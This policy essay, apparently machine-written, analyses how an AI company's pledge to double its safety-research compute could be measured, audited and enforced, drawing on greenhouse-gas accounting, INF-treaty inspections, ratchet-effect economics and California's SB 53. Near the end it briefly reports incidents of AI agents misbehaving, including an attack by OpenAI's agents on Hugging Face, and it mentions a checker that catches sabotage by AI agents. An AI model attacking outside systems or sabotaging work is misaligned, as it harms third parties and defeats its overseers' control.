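The new text still measures only hours. The company could reach 24 units by running the same weapons test a thousand times, and an honest auditor would have to agree that every job was safety research. Publishing descriptions of the sampled projects would embarrass a company that did this, but the clause would still allow the repeated tests. A promise about results would avoid this problem, but there is no agreed way to measure results.

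### Keeping the baseline comparable

The company will change between 2026 and 2029. It may buy a rival, move work to a partner or find a mistake in its old accounts. Climate accountants have dealt with such changes since the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of rules for counting a company's emissions, first appeared in 2001.

A company that promises to cut emissions compares each year's emissions with those of a base year. If it sells a factory, its own emissions fall, though the factory goes on polluting under a new owner. *Tracking Emissions Over Time*, the guide for the American government's Climate Leaders programme, gives an example. A company has three business units that each emit 25 tonnes in the base year, 75 in total. In the second year each emits 30. The company then sells one unit and emits 60 tonnes, which looks like a cut of 15. Under the programme's rules, it must subtract the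 sold unit's 25 tonnes from the base year. The base becomes 50 tonnes, so the company's emissions have risen by 10.

A company that buys a factory adds the factory's base-year emissions to its own, unless the factory did not exist in that year.

GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Frequently Asked Questions* gives three reasons to recalculate base-year emissions: a significant change in what the company owns or outsources, a significant change in method or data, and the discovery of significant errors. Ordinary growth is not a reason, because extra production emits more gas. The company decides what counts as "significant" and must disclose its threshold, and the verifier checks that the company sticks to it. The rule applies whether a recalculation helps or hurts the company.

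An AI company needs the same protection against changes in what it owns. Suppose the invented company moves some of its model training to a sister company. That training used 40 units in 2026 and would use 80 in 2027, which leaves 120 units of research in 2027. Twelve percent of 120 is only 14.4 units, so moving work between two legal entities has cut the required safety research by 9.6 units. If the company recalculates its 2026 figures without the moved training, safety research becomes 6 units out of 60, or 10 percent. The 2027 target becomes 20 percent of 120, which is the original 24 units.

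A change in method is harder because it requires old records. If the company and its auditor later agree that some interpretability work belongs in safety research, they have to sort the 2026 jobs again. Climate Leaders let companies that lacked the data to recalculate old figures either estimate them or simply disclose the change, repeating the disclosure every year so that new readers would not be misled. This is a poor substitute for recalculating from records, which is why the company keeps its job records until 2032.

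Recalculation thresholds also cause trouble. Some climate programmes set them at 5 percent or less. Suppose the auditor finds that safety research in 2026 was actually 6.2 units. The error is about 3 percent, so a company with a 5 percent threshold could ignore it. But the corrected target is 24.8 units, and a company that had used 24.2 would have missed it. A member of the working group revising the climate rules raised this objection in August 2026, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Meeting Minutes* (2026). Others warned that small changes can add up over several years, and that recalculation can make audits much more expensive.

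A sensible compromise is to ignore small errors unless they determine whether the company kept its promise. The climate rules may not settle this soon, since Trellis reports that a public draft of the revised standard is now due in the second quarter of 2027.

### Checking the starting figures on site

A company that must double its safety research has a reason to understate how much it did at the start. If the invented company declares 4 units for 2026 when it did 6, its target falls from 24 units to 16. It also has a reason to overstate its work in 2027, so an auditor has to look for hidden safety work in the first year and inflated safety work afterwards.

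The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the 1987 INF treaty, in which they agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles. Each had to declare how many it owned and could gain by leaving some off the list. A history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists describes what they did.

On 1 June 1988, the day the treaty took effect, the two sides exchanged updated lists. The Soviet Union declared 5,439 missiles, launchers and other items at 130 sites, and the United States declared 2,332 at 31. Inspectors had to visit the sites 30 to 90 days later to confirm or correct the numbers. They could look inside any building, container or vehicle large enough to hold an item that the treaty covered.

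By the end of August the Americans had carried out 114 inspections covering 129 Soviet sites. At the remaining site, an assembly plant at Votkinsk, they posted permanent monitors instead. A Soviet general explained at the time that inspectors named a site only after arriving in the country. Their hosts then had nine hours to get them there.

One American team also measured a randomly chosen missile, launcher and piece of equipment of each Soviet type, according to the Federation of American Scientists history. Later teams used those measurements to tell treaty items from everything else. Annex C is meant to serve the same purpose. The auditor sorts 50 real jobs from 2026 at the start, before the company has decided which future work it would like to call safety research.

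The rest of the procedure also carries over fairly well. The company declares its figures before it knows what the auditor will look at. Within 90 days, the auditor picks 20 days of 2026 without warning and sorts every large job that ran on those days.

But inspectors can measure a missile's length and weight, whereas the purpose of a research job depends partly on what someone intended. The two governments could also inspect each other, so each risked losing its own access if it obstructed the other's inspectors. A company has no right to inspect its auditor, so it has no such access to lose.

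Even a good baseline check doesn't cover later years, so a company's promise that runs to 2029 needs checks that run at least as long. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the INF Treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for another five, and inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty, which lapsed in August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*.

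### What the strict text costs

The clause requires the largest increases from companies that used the largest share of their research compute for safety in 2026. A company that used 1 percent that year can satisfy the clause with 2 percent, while the invented company needs 12 percent and a company that had reached 20 percent would need 40.

One answer is to set a common level, so that every company must reach 12 percent and those already above it must not fall. This is fairer, but it requires nothing new from a company already at 12 percent, and it works only if all the companies classify their work the same way.

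Another option is to use an earlier base year. Suppose the invented company used 2 percent in 2023 and promises to add 10 percentage points to that. It has already added 4 points, so it must add another 6. A company that stood at 1 percent in both years must add all 10. The working group on the climate rules leans towards this approach. In an informal poll, 24 of 35 members fully supported advising companies to choose the earliest relevant year for which they have good data, and the other 11 wanted only small edits. However, an AI company may not have labelled its jobs in 2023, and donors' climate records for 2009 show what can go wrong when someone reconstructs a baseline years later.

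**Cutting before the baseline.** If a company knows that next year's figure will become its baseline, it has a reason to do less next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect. Bhaskar's *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* gives the classic case of the Soviet factory. If it met or beat its plan, the planners raised its later targets, so its manager had less reason to try hard. Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) describes the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning, and models a firm that weighs the reward for doing better now against the tougher targets that follow.

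The incentive can be large. If the company had known during 2026 that it would have to double its share, it could have cut safety research from 6 units to 4 and so lowered its 2027 target from 24 units to 16. An inspector could have corrected a false declaration but not this, because the cut would have been real.

How often people respond to this incentive is less certain. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) ran a laboratory experiment, reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, and found substantial ratchet effects that nearly disappeared once there was competition in the labour market. That is little reassurance here, because workers can leave an employer who keeps raising the target, but a company cannot switch to another public. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) warns that the tests in earlier research could report an effect among managers where none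 exists.

The remedy is to use a baseline period that ended before anyone proposed the promise, so the government in the example waited for the 2026 accounts to close. Fixing the target until 2029 also helps, since good results in 2027 do not raise the target for 2028. But a company that follows politics may see a pledge coming a year ahead, and if everyone expects a new promise for 2030, it has a reason to cut its share in 2029. The minimum for that year limits the cut, but the company could still drop from 15 percent to 12. Averaging the baseline over three years reduces the gain from a last-minute cut. If the company's shares were 6, 6 and 4 percent, the average would be 5.3 percent, and the cut would save it fewer than 3 units in 2027 instead of 8.

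**Useful work outside the definition.** Annex B is meant to stop the company from meeting the 24 units by taking resources from useful mixed work, such as the code checker that catches sabotage by AI agents. But it sets a minimum in hours, so when research doubles, the annex B work can keep its hours and still shrink by half as a share of the total. It also can't protect a kind of work that nobody had thought of in 2026. The company and the auditor could review the list every year, but each review is a chance to widen the definition, so they should sort the 2026 jobs again under the new list each time.

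Under the following assumptions, checking adds about 1 percent to the cost of the safety research. Suppose the auditor samples 300 jobs to check the baseline and 60 more each quarter, and two people each spend an hour independently classifying every job. That takes 600 hours for the baseline and 480 for a year of quarterly samples, which at $500 an hour costs $540,000. If an H100-hour costs $2, the 24 units of safety research cost $48 million.

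These prices are invented, and they leave out the company's own record-keeping, which could cost more. The main saving comes from checking heavily once and lightly afterwards, as the missile inspectors did. A company a tenth of the size would still need almost as large a sample, so checking would cost it about 10 percent. Small companies could share an auditor or report once a year, though mistakes would then be found later. If a company pays its auditor directly, the auditor again has a reason to be lenient, even if the government chose it. A levy on all the signatories would weaken that incentive, but it would require a law or an agreement among them.

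### What makes a false report costly

The seventh passage depends on the company's honesty, because a company that falsifies its accounts will not announce a shortfall. The law can help, since it punishes false statements more readily than broken promises. A company that reports 24 units when it logged 14 has made a false statement.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Deception can include misleading the public about what a product can do, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. To act against a misleading report on research compute, the FTC would have to treat the report as a claim that matters to consumers. The company's lawyer could argue that nobody chooses a chatbot because of how its maker divides its chips. The company can weaken that argument by advertising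 the promise to customers.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, fits the problem better. La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and puts extra duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Those companies must publish a safety framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

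A company could therefore put all seven passages into its framework, so that a false report on them would be a false statement about the framework. For compute accounts, Dean and Larsen recommend that companies start this way and later move to a channel with "real liability", such as financial disclosures.

SB 53 has three weak points for this purpose. First, the penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company with the extra duties, and a far smaller share for the largest. Second, the law excuses a statement that was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time, which is an easy defence when a definition is vague. The sorted examples in annex C make that defence harder, because a company would have to explain why it labelled a job differently from one just like it. Third, a company can remove the promise from its framework, as long as it publishes the change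 and its reasons.

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that the legislature weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry and gave up provisions on liability.

The auditor should also face consequences for careless work. An accountant who approves false accounts for a listed company can face lawsuits from investors and sanctions from regulators. An auditor of compute accounts usually owes its duties to whoever signed the contract. If that is the AI company, only the company that benefited from a lenient report can sue over it. The government could sign the contract instead and require the auditor to accept liability to the public for careless work, up to a stated sum. Auditors would charge more for that, and some would refuse. Carelessness is also hard to prove without an agreed auditing standard, and none exists yet for AI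 companies.

An audit could protect a company that doesn't deserve it. The Cato Institute asks whether a favourable audit under the White House accord would signal that the government will not take legal action. A drafter can address this with one sentence stating that the auditor's approval is no defence if the company gave the auditor false records.

### What authorities had enforced by December 2026

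The known cases had produced investigations and a lawsuit. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that, as of 1 October 2026, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation by OpenAI, Anthropic or the other companies it was investigating. The FTC then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on security incidents, safeguards and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials are the most relevant because they could show what the companies promised the public.

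California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring whether the industry obeyed California's laws. Engadget reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws.

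All of this followed incidents in which models did things they should not have done. None of it seems to have concerned a false report about safety research, and no penalty for such a report appears to have followed by December. The FTC and state attorneys general may be able to demand a company's records, but they would first need a reason to suspect its figures were wrong. The quarterly samples are meant to provide that reason.

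In November, California was still working out how to apply SB 53. One of the choices it faced was how detailed safety frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. If the state accepts short, general frameworks, a company can leave out any promise about compute, and there will be no statement about it to penalize under SB 53.
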